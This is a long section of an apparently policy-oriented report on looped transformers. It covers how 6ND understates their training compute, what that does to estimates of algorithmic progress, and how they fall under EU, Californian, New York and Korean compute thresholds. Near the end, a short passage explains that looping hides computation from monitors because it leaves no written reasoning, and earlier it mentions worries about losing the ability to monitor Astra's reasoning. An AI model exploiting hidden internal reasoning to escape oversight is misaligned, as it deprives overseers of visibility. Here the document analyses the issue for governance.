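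If an analyst adds a looped model to such data, 6ND underestimates its training compute, which inflates the estimate of progress. For the example model, with 123 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, 6ND puts training compute at 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP. The model performs like a conventional one with 210 billion parameters, so it seems 1.7 times as efficient as a conventional model. At a halving of required compute every eight months, that counts as six months of progress. The run actually took 5×10²⁵ FLOP, so it was half as efficient as a conventional one, which amounts to eight months of regress. Using 6ND therefore overstates progress by 14 months.

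Effective compute is 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP whether calculated as 1.7 times the 6ND estimate or as half the compute the run actually used. Undercounting a looped model's compute therefore shifts some credit from hardware to algorithms without changing the estimate of the field's total progress. Ho and colleagues attributed slightly under two-thirds of the growth since 2014 to hardware, and undercounting looped models' compute would lower that share.

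Some forecasts depend on this split. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, discusses a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods that produce better AI systems, without needing many more chips. Whether that could happen depends on how much software progress a given amount of research effort yields, and higher estimates of past software progress make it look more likely. Leaving out the compute that loops use would raise these estimates.

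Recurrent depth should not affect the rate Ho and colleagues published, because their data ends in 2023, before the looped language models of 2025. The older recurrent networks in the data, such as LSTMs, use each weight once per token, so the 6ND estimate of training compute holds for them.

Newer estimates are more vulnerable to undercounted compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with benchmark scores for models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a rate of 16 to 60 times a year. The method draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute to date, so a model with undercounted compute is especially likely to be included. The 6ND formula gives Huginn about a seventh of its operation count, and one such point could make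 the line much steeper.

### Forecasts from measured compute

A forecast that calculates compute from chips and running time doesn't need a parameter count. It assumes that spending on compute will grow at some rate, that chips will deliver a certain number of FLOP per dollar, and that each FLOP will achieve more every year. Looping affects only the last assumption, as a gain or loss in efficiency like any other change of architecture. Epoch AI defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute.

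The efficiency effect seems modest next to the overall trend. Ho's best guess in the newsletter is that software progress is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the saving that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found in experiments equals less than two months of progress. They needed 1.36 times less compute with a growing loop count than with a standard transformer. Losing a factor of two, as in the worked example, would set progress back about four months.

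Those effects could change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small training runs. These accounted for less than a factor of 10 of Ho's estimated 22,000-fold gain, and other innovations from a literature survey added less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest comes from methods that help more in larger runs. In Ho's account of the paper's results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

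Vegesna and Dahal expect the same of depth. They project that models that grow during training will improve on standard transformers by a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents, 0.1112 and 0.1168, which makes the advantage grow by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. Both work at Q Labs, which develops these architectures. Even if they are right, the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP would equal about six months of progress at Ho's rate, and most of it comes from growth and normalisation, not from repeating weights.

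### When text is scarce

Some forecasts predict that training compute will level off because developers will run out of good text. The reasoning goes:

1. Compute is growing faster than the stock of high-quality text.
2. With a fixed amount of text, a developer can use more compute only by training a bigger model or repeating the text.
3. Bigger models and repeated text soon stop helping.

With 20 trillion tokens of training text and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest compute-optimal model has a trillion parameters and takes 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP to train. Looping increases compute per token without adding weights. If the same model ran 80% of its weights four times, it would use 4.1×10²⁶ FLOP on the same text. A forecast that ignores looping will set the ceiling on training compute too low, provided the extra compute improves the model.

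Looping is a poor use of compute when a model sees each text only once. At φ = 0.46, the looped model would perform like a conventional model with 1.7 trillion parameters, although a conventional model with the same compute could have 3.4 trillion. Looping does better when training repeats the text, and Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found a saving of a factor of 2.2 in that case.

A second experiment with scarce text found that recurrence had a large advantage over bigger models but only a small one over leaving the model unchanged. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million words, repeated ten times, and tested them on English grammar. They registered the main comparison in advance and trained each model three times.

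| Model | Parameters | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 97 million | 75.2% |
| 12 layers, run four times | 97 million | 76.2% |
| 24 distinct layers | about 180 million | 73.8% |
| 48 distinct layers | about 350 million | 70.8% |

The looped model scored 5.4 points higher than the 48-layer model, using the same compute per token. The deeper models fitted the training text better but generalised worse, which is the usual sign of memorising. The looped model used four times the compute of the plain 12-layer model but scored only about one point higher, with a p-value of 0.12. Hotta and colleagues gave every model the same penalty on large weights. Bigger models generally need a stronger penalty, so a better-tuned 48-layer model might have scored closer to the looped one.

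Extra loops raised reasoning scores more in larger runs. In *Closing the Loop*, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat a conventional model of the same size, trained on the same data, on all 12 benchmarks. It gained 14 points on mathematics word problems and 22 on a reading test that requires some arithmetic. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi compared a looped model trained on about 3 trillion tokens with a conventional one trained on about 6 trillion, using about 1.5×10²² FLOP for each. The looped model matched the conventional model's reasoning scores, but its average over 14 benchmarks was lower, at 46.7 against 50.2.

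Developers can therefore use more compute to improve some capabilities without new text, and a ceiling calculated from 6ND is too low for reasoning, though it may be about right for factual knowledge. Nobody has measured the effect with trillions of tokens repeated many times, so there is no good basis for estimating how much higher the ceiling should be. The ceiling is also not a hard limit, because developers train on synthetic text too.

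### What forecasters have said

Forecasters have said little about looped models in 2026, and there is no sign that they have changed their methods. Epoch AI's page on estimation gives no formula for looped transformers. No title in its newsletter from August to early October, around the release of GPT-6 Astra, or on its *Our latest work* from 4 November to 3 December concerns looping. *AI software progress*, which collects Epoch AI's work on training efficiency, covers Astra through the organisation's capabilities index, on which Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI changed how it calculates that index in November, but the index measures benchmark performance and doesn't use parameter counts.

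Most public discussion of Astra's architecture was about safety. Fortune reported that researchers worried about losing the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses whether OpenAI has started a race towards models that loop more and more.

The best argument for the existing methods is that loop counts are small. GLM-5.4 runs 36% more layers than it stores, and its conversion probably added about 10% to its training compute. Differences this small are far below the uncertainty in most outside estimates. Epoch AI gives its most confident compute estimates an uncertainty of a factor of 3 in either direction. The factor is 10 for its middle grade and about 31 for estimates that depend on guesses about training time and hardware, such as its figure for GPT-4. Published estimates of software progress range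 from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold improvement per year.

The forum poster guesses that Astra has three or four loops, and Fortune reported that only part of the model loops. If that part holds between half and 80% of the weights a token uses, and the model looped throughout training, 6ND would underestimate training compute by a factor of 2 to 3.4. For a closed model, this error is still smaller than the other uncertainties.

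But those uncertainties are partly random and tend to average out over many models, whereas 6ND is always too low for a dense looped model. If every leading developer switched to the design in the worked example within one year, analysts who kept using 6ND would overestimate that year's algorithmic progress by a factor of 3.4. The following year's estimate would be right again, unless loop counts kept rising.

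Whether loop counts will rise depends partly on memory. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi used their law to find the best design for a fixed training budget of 5×10²¹ FLOP. With 3 gigabytes for the weights, the best design was a model that loops twice, and with 10 gigabytes it was a larger model that doesn't loop at all. By this reasoning, companies that run models in large data centres have little reason to loop many times, and the memory savings matter most on phones and laptops. Vegesna and Dahal, by contrast, say they are aiming for networks with ten million layers.

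## What legal thresholds count

Laws that single out large AI models mostly use training compute, and in a few places parameter count. Each additional loop through a model's layers adds to its training compute, provided all the operations are counted, but not to its parameter count. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of threshold, and the European Commission's instructions for estimating training compute offer the shortcut 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

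### Parameters in the AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act calls these developers providers.

The legal definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, but under Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The recital doesn't define a parameter, but the word normally means a stored weight, so the threshold refers to unique parameters and extra loops don't change the count. A conventional 20-layer model with a billion weights reaches the threshold. The four-loop version does the same amount of computation per token but stores only 400 million weights, so it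 falls short. Its loss-equivalent size, about 580 million, is also below the threshold.

The number of parameters is also one of the criteria in Annex XIII for deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Other criteria include the size of the training data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A looped model that looks small by its parameter count can therefore still be assessed by its training compute.

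Providers must document the model's architecture, number of parameters and training compute, so the EU's AI Office can find out the loop count by asking. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later.

### The thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP

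In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced the billion-parameter threshold with a compute threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model of that size on about 17 trillion tokens.

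The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a very capable model may count as general-purpose even if its training compute is below the threshold. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission argued that training compute is convenient because it combines parameter count and the number of training examples, and is "typically proportional" to their product. For looped models, that ratio depends on the loop count. A conventional billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, while a looped model of the same size that runs half its weights four times reaches it after about 6.7 trillion.

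The parameter figure and the compute figure can give different results even for models without loops. One of the eight anonymous models that the Commission used to justify its threshold has 600 million parameters but took 1.3×10²³ FLOP to train, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5×10²² FLOP.

A higher threshold, which unlike the 10²³ figure is in the law itself, identifies models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

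The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, leaves the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10²⁵ threshold and Annex XIII unchanged. The Commission can still change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April it still had not committed to an update. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, still gives the guideline figure as 10²³ FLOP.

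### The Commission's rules for counting

An annex to the guidelines defines training compute for the 10²³ threshold as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the 10²⁵ threshold, it is the cumulative total, which also includes activities such as fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. Providers can leave out model evaluations, failed experiments and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

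The annex gives two methods of estimation. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U their average utilization. Epoch AI uses this GPU-hours method, which works unchanged for looped models.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes made in training by the number of operations in a full pass, meaning one forward and one backward pass together. A full pass through a looped model includes every loop, so this rule is correct for looped models too. The annex then adds that, for "some dense large language models", providers can approximate the result as

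C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the total number of model parameters, so this is the 6ND formula with another letter.

The annex does not exclude looped models from the shortcut by name. The word "dense" excludes mixture-of-experts models, but Huginn and Ouro are dense. A footnote defines "large" as having well over one twelfth as many parameters as there are tokens in the context. For a context of a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000, so the condition excludes almost nothing. The footnote seems to be mistaken, because Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, stated the condition for the model's width, where it does matter. Only the word "some" in the annex leaves room for an exception.

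The annex also treats repeated data differently from repeated weights. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters for 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens. The Commission counts this as 10 trillion tokens because each pass takes new computation. A weight that runs 164 times also takes new computation each time, but the parameter count P includes it only once.

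### When the shortcut breaks the 30% rule

Providers can use any method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate within 30% "of the reported estimate". This limits the shortcut. A looped model that trains with full backpropagation takes 1 + f(r − 1) times the compute that 6PD gives, where f is the looped share and r the loop count. If a provider reports 6PD, the error is

6PD · [1 + f(r − 1)] − 6PD = f(r − 1) · 6PD

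As a fraction of the reported estimate, this is f(r − 1). The shortcut therefore breaks the rule when

f(r − 1) > 0.3

If the margin were 30% of the true amount instead, the limit would be 0.43.

| Loop count r | Largest looped share for which 6PD is within 30% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 8 | 4.3% |
| 32 | 1% |

Most looped models exceed these shares, including Ouro, LoopCoder-v2 and Nanbeige4.2-3B. GLM-5.4, which runs 36% of its layers twice, would narrowly exceed the limit if it had looped from the start. Z.ai probably added the loop late in training, so 6PD with active parameters should be only about 10% too low.

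With backpropagation truncated to the last k loops, (r + 2k)/3 replaces r. A model that loops twice and backpropagates through only the last loop exceeds the margin only if more than 90% of its weights are in the recurrent block.

The margin covers all errors together, so leaving out attention uses up some of it. A provider who knows the loop count also cannot use the margin to justify relying on 6PD, because 6PD would not be that provider's best judgement. 6PD is more likely to mislead someone who has only the published parameter count and token count.

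### Huginn and the 10²³ threshold

Huginn shows how much depends on the counting method, although the law itself probably wouldn't apply to it as a research model.

| How the compute is counted | FLOP | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD | 1.7×10²² | no |
| Operations on the layers' weights, every loop | 1.2×10²³ | yes |
| The same with exact layer sizes, attention and the output layer | 1.5×10²³ | yes |
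| The same, but only loops with gradients | about 8×10²² | no |
| GPU hours at 50% utilization | up to 3.6×10²³ | yes |

Huginn is well below the threshold by the shortcut but above it by the annex's general rule. The two operation counts that include every loop differ by 23%, so a provider could report the simpler one and stay within the 30% margin. Both leave out the recomputed passes in Huginn's training, as the annex allows. The GPU-hours figure includes them and assumes 50% utilization, as the Commission does in its own examples. Huginn's real utilization was about 30%, so this estimate is about 1.7 times too high. The excess is 40% of the reported figure, which is outside the margin.

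The fourth row depends on the meaning of "directly contributing to parameter updates". In Huginn's training, gradients went through only the last 8 of about 32 loops. A provider could argue that the earlier loops don't contribute directly, which would put the model below the threshold. The annex has no rule for such loops. Counting them seems the better reading, because the last 8 loops start from the state the earlier ones produced, and the general rule includes all the operations in a pass.

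The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. Every row of the table exceeds that figure, so the question would not have arisen under the draft. The Commission raised the threshold because the models below 10²³ in its draft were research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative.

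### A model below a billion parameters

Huginn has more than a billion parameters, so recital 98 and a proper operation count agree about it. They disagree about a smaller model that loops more of its weights. Take a model with 0.5 billion parameters that runs 90% of them eight times and trains on 5 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives

6 × 0.5×10⁹ × 5×10¹² = 1.5×10²² FLOP

The correction factor is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, so the actual training compute is about 1.1×10²³ FLOP. The model has half the parameter count given in recital 98 but exceeds the Commission's compute threshold. Its compute-equivalent size is 3.65 billion parameters, and its loss-equivalent size is about 1.2 billion, using Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent of 0.46. It should therefore predict text about as well as a conventional model with slightly more parameters than the recital's figure.

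The Commission's indicative criterion uses compute, so it covers this model. But the model only narrowly exceeds the threshold, and a different training method could put it below. If gradients went through only the last four of the eight loops, the total would be 7.4×10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. The model exceeds it only if gradients go through at least seven loops. The error margin could also change the result, since an estimate of 8.5×10²² FLOP would be below the threshold but within 30% of the actual compute.

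A conventional model can also pass 10²³ FLOP with fewer than a billion parameters, as in the Commission's 600-million-parameter example. That model took 60,000 training tokens per parameter, whereas the looped model needs 10,000.

### Models near 10²⁵ FLOP

Training a conventional dense model on 15 trillion tokens takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has more than about 111 billion parameters. If the model runs 80% of its weights four times, it passes that threshold at about 33 billion parameters. Providers have to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and then monitor it. Adding loops later, or raising the loop count during training, can therefore create a duty to notify that did not exist under the original plan.

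GLM-5.4 is the only released looped model near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Its pretraining took about 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP if converting it to a looped model added 10%. Since later training by the same company counts towards the same model, fine-tuning and other training that took more than about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP would push it over the threshold. Any of this training that Z.ai did with the loop active would have taken about a third more compute per token. The shortcut 6PD doesn't work here because P counts all 744 billion parameters, which gives 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 13 times the threshold.

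A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can still try to convince the European Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission advises providers to support this argument with details such as the architecture and the number of parameters. The provider of a looped model might have a good case. If the 80% design above took 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP to train, it would reach the same loss as a conventional model trained with about half as much compute, which is below the threshold. This again assumes an exponent of 0.46, which Schwethelm and colleagues fitted at budgets 700,000 times smaller. But the provider has the burden of proof, and the Commission compares capabilities and benchmark scores, not loss.

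### Adding loops to someone else's model

A company that modifies another provider's model can become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

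Suppose the original is a conventional model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. It took 7.2×10²³ FLOP, so the limit is 2.4×10²³. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights would reach it after 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number. If the company first makes half the weights loop four times, each token costs 2.5 times as much, and the limit comes after 2 trillion tokens. In general, the number of tokens is

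D / (3 · [1 + f(r − 1)])

where D is the number of tokens in the original training. A company that used the shortcut for its own training would calculate 9.6×10²² FLOP at 2 trillion tokens, or 13% of the original compute, and would not realise that it had reached a third.

The error goes the other way if the original model already loops and the company knows only its size and token count. For Huginn, a third of the 6PD estimate is 5.6×10²¹ FLOP, while a third of the operation count is about 5×10²². The company would conclude that it had become a provider long before it had. If it kept the loop count the same and used 6PD for both models, the errors would cancel.

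A company can also add loops with almost no training, as Titus did with Qwen4-35B. This took far less than a third of the original training compute, so the criterion would not make Titus a provider. Running Huginn with more loops uses no training compute. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator. A loop that made a model much more capable without retraining could meet the test and still fall below the compute limit.

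### Thresholds outside the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold is a count of operations, so it includes every loop, and a developer who used 6ND for a looped model would get the wrong total. The law gives no formula for the count and no error margin.

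California, unlike the EU, has no one-third allowance for converted models. Someone who adds loops to a finished model and trains it further has to add the new compute to that of the original run. If the original run used more than 10²⁶ operations, the modified model is over the threshold too, however short the extra training.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed further required a compute cost above $100 million, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Looping raises both the number of operations and the compute cost, so it moves a model toward the thresholds in either version.

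At the federal level, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has the same 10²⁶ threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made the clearest use of parameter counts in US rules. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included having at least tens of billions of parameters, so a developer could have kept a model outside the category by storing fewer weights and running them more often. The order's interim reporting rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it would still have covered a looped model trained with enough compute.

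South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases safety duties on cumulative training compute, and the government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

None of these texts mentions layers, loops or recurrent computation. Whether looping matters depends on the quantity that each one uses.

| Rule | Quantity | Threshold | Effect of training with an extra loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, recital 98 | Unique parameters | 1 billion | None |
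| EU, Annex XIII | Parameters, compute and other criteria | No fixed number | Raises the compute criterion only |
| EU, Commission guidelines | Training compute | 10²³ FLOP | Raises the total, but not a 6PD estimate |
| EU, Article 51 | Cumulative training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | Raises the total, but not a 6PD estimate |
| EU, rule for modified models | Compute of the modification | A third of the original | Raises the total |
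| California, SB 53 | Cumulative training operations | 10²⁶ | Raises the total |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training operations | 10²⁶ | Raises the total |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | Raises the total |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Parameters, and training operations for reporting | Tens of billions; 10²⁶ | Raises the operations only |

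## Whether training compute still works as a regulatory trigger

A count that includes every loop gives regulators the right number of operations. It is only useful as a trigger for legal duties if that number still indicates which models deserve attention. The main case that it does comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, apply the same reasoning to the AI Act. The argument has four premises:

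1. Training compute tracks capability, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. A developer can estimate it before training and measure it before release.
3. It is hard to hide, and hard to reduce without making the model worse.
4. It tracks cost, so a threshold spares small developers.

Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, after which capability tests would determine which precautions the developer must take. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because it correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and each correlation is imperfect. The EU treats online platforms similarly, requiring those with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks whether or not anyone has shown them to be harmful.

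### Compute and capability

A compute threshold can fail by flagging a harmless model or by missing a dangerous one, and the second failure is worse. Looping would make dangerous models easier to miss if it let developers reach a given capability with much less training compute than a conventional model needs. For dense models, most evidence suggests that looping takes more compute instead. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a model with four loops needs about 1.7 times the compute of a conventional one to reach the same loss. *How to Loop Your Transformer*, a paper from Meta, reports that giving each loop a small set of its own weights improved looped models, but a conventional model with twice as many layers still did better at about the same training compute. A dense looped model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore usually weaker than a conventional one trained with the same amount,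 so a regulator who treats them alike errs on the side of caution.

Some looped models do save compute. The SMELT study found savings of 7% to 18% for mixture-of-experts models. At 18%, a looped model could match a conventional one trained at the EU's threshold while using only 8.2×10²⁴ FLOP. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found a larger saving, a factor of 2.2, when training repeats the same text. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit for large mixture-of-experts models at equal FLOP as unclear, because the model tends to route tokens to the same experts on every loop, and proposes a separate router for each loop to correct this. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) reports that a looped model reached the same loss as a conventional one with 1.7 times fewer training tokens, but looped models usually use more compute per token.

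Even a factor of 2.2 equals only about four months of software progress at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. Looping therefore weakens a fixed threshold as other efficiency improvements do, but by less than many of them.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that the link between compute and risk is weak even for models without loops, because better data and training methods let small models overtake much larger ones. She cites Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She adds that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

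Looped models are another example of how training compute doesn't determine performance. Two models each trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP on 20 trillion tokens could perform like conventional models with 417 billion and about 210 billion parameters, and a regulator who knows only the compute can't tell which is which.

Hooker compares small and large models by parameter count, but a small model trained on a great deal of text can use nearly as much compute as a large one. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues, who answer Hooker point by point, want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of a fixed level of capability, and recommend raising the EU's figure to 10²⁶ FLOP. They add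 that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. That power answers only part of the objection, because someone has to notice a capable model before the Commission can designate it.

### Measuring, hiding and paying for compute

Developers of looped models can still estimate training compute in advance because they choose the loop count and the other inputs to the estimate. If the loop count varies by token, they have to assume an average and correct it during training.

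Outsiders have more trouble estimating training compute. Erben and colleagues warn that a parameter count isn't enough for models that reuse parameters, but their examples are image models and attention, not recurrent depth. In most cases they recommend 6ND, or six operations per parameter per training token, because it came within about 6% of a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model. For Huginn, a recurrent-depth model, that estimate is too low by a factor of seven.

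Heim and Koessler consider the exact counting method unimportant because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the 1.6-fold error for Nanbeige4.2-3B amounts to four months of growth, and Huginn's error to 17 months. The argument therefore holds for the loop counts in most released models, but not for a design like Huginn that loops 32 times.

Loops can help a developer stay under a threshold set in parameters, but not one set in operations. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that compute thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. For a dense model, that is a reason to avoid loops, since new weights usually make better use of the same operations.

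A developer could still report too little compute by applying 6ND to a looped model. Erben and colleagues want developers to report one compute estimate from hardware and one from the architecture, and would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a violation. Huginn would be a borderline case because its 6ND figure is about a tenth of the estimate from its measured GPU speed, which includes recomputed passes, and about a seventh of a full operation count. A model that runs its whole stack twice would show a roughly twofold gap, which Erben and colleagues consider normal between honest estimates.

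The other check, which looks for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, would work better on Huginn. Huginn roughly matched a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, so a reported figure of 1.7×10²² FLOP would make it seem about six times as efficient as that model, which would stand out.

The claim that compute thresholds spare small developers also holds for looped models, because an extra loop takes about as much GPU time as new layers of the same size. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million and of 10²⁶ at $70 million, counting only the final run and assuming cheap chip rental. At that rate, the Commission's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models costs about $70,000 to reach, so it would not spare small companies even without loops. Falling prices matter more here than loops do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median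 forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

### Loop counts chosen after training

Looping substantially weakens the link between training compute and capability when users can change the loop count. Whoever runs Huginn can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. According to Raschka, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, mostly levels off after about eight loops, while its scores on mathematics and coding benefit from more. Its capability therefore varies with the loop count, even though its weights and training compute stay the same. A regulator who tested the model at eight loops would underestimate what it can do at 32.

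In Huginn and Prairie's models, the gains from running more loops have so far flattened near the average loop count used in training. Training compute therefore includes about as many loops as a user can usefully run, so the threshold still accounts for close to the best performance these models can reach.

That limit may not be permanent. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found that looped models can lose correct intermediate results when later loops overwrite them. Liu added a connection that controls how much of each update the model accepts. With it, a model with 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudokus and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. Bai's design also lets a language model use more loops than it did in training. However, a Sudoku has one answer that a model can approach step by step,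 and nobody has shown gains over so many loops in a general language model. If someone does, training compute will be a poor guide to what that model can do.

Other people can also add loops to a released model, using too little training to reach any threshold. Titus did this with Qwen4-35B and lists four model families that he has looped, the largest with 552 billion parameters.

### Loops compared with long visible reasoning

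Capability that depends on compute in use was a problem for thresholds before looped models spread. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough rule for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more compute per task performs like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP. The model would be below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold now in force but as capable as models well above them. Ord acknowledges that many methods stop improving long before compute per task has increased by a factor of 10,000, but expects developers to keep raising that limit.

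Applying Ord's rule to loops shows how small their contribution is by comparison.

| Source of extra compute in use | Compute multiplied by | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4's second pass | 1.36 | 1.2 times |
| Looping 80% of the weights four times | 3.4 | 2.4 times |
| 100 times more written reasoning | 100 | 25 times |
| 10,000 times more written reasoning | 10,000 | 630 times |

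Ord's rule probably overstates the benefit of looping. With Schwethelm's exponent, the model in the second row performs like a conventional one with only 1.7 times its parameters. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that leading labs have scaled up reasoning at the time of use by a factor of 10,000 since GPT-3, while released models for practical use loop two to four times. A regulator concerned about compute in use should therefore consider written reasoning before looping.

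Training-compute thresholds also account for loops better than for written reasoning. If a model runs four loops in both training and use, its training total includes the compute for looping but not the compute for reasoning it writes for users. Erben and colleagues exclude inference compute from the threshold because the people who deploy a model usually control that compute. This makes sense for written reasoning and for Huginn's adjustable loops, but a fixed loop count is chosen by the developer.

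Looping makes models harder to monitor because the extra computation leaves no text. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that a model's final internal state holds about 100,000 bits, and that writing a token reduces this to about 17. A loop instead passes on the whole state. Training compute doesn't measure how much hidden reasoning a model does or what that reasoning contains.

Several papers from 2026 propose rules on the compute used to run models, alongside training thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an emerging view that thresholds are still useful for screening models but aren't sufficient on their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists reasoning, repeated sampling and document retrieval as ways to change a model's risk without more training compute. These arguments apply equally to loops that users add after training.

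### What parameter count still measures

Heim and Koessler rate parameter count as easy to measure but only weakly to moderately related to risk. They also consider it largely redundant, because for a given architecture and a compute-optimal run, training compute implies the number of parameters. Looping removes that redundancy. The same training compute can produce either a conventional model with 417 billion parameters or a looped one that stores 123 billion, which affects how easily the model can be stored, copied or stolen.

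At two bytes per weight, the conventional model takes up 834 gigabytes and the looped one 246. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the conventional model takes almost two hours to copy and the looped one about 33 minutes. Developers can also shrink the files by storing weights less precisely. Inkling 2 Mini fits 26 billion parameters into a 20-gigabyte file, or about six bits per weight. The size of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its total parameter count, because a copy has to include all the experts.

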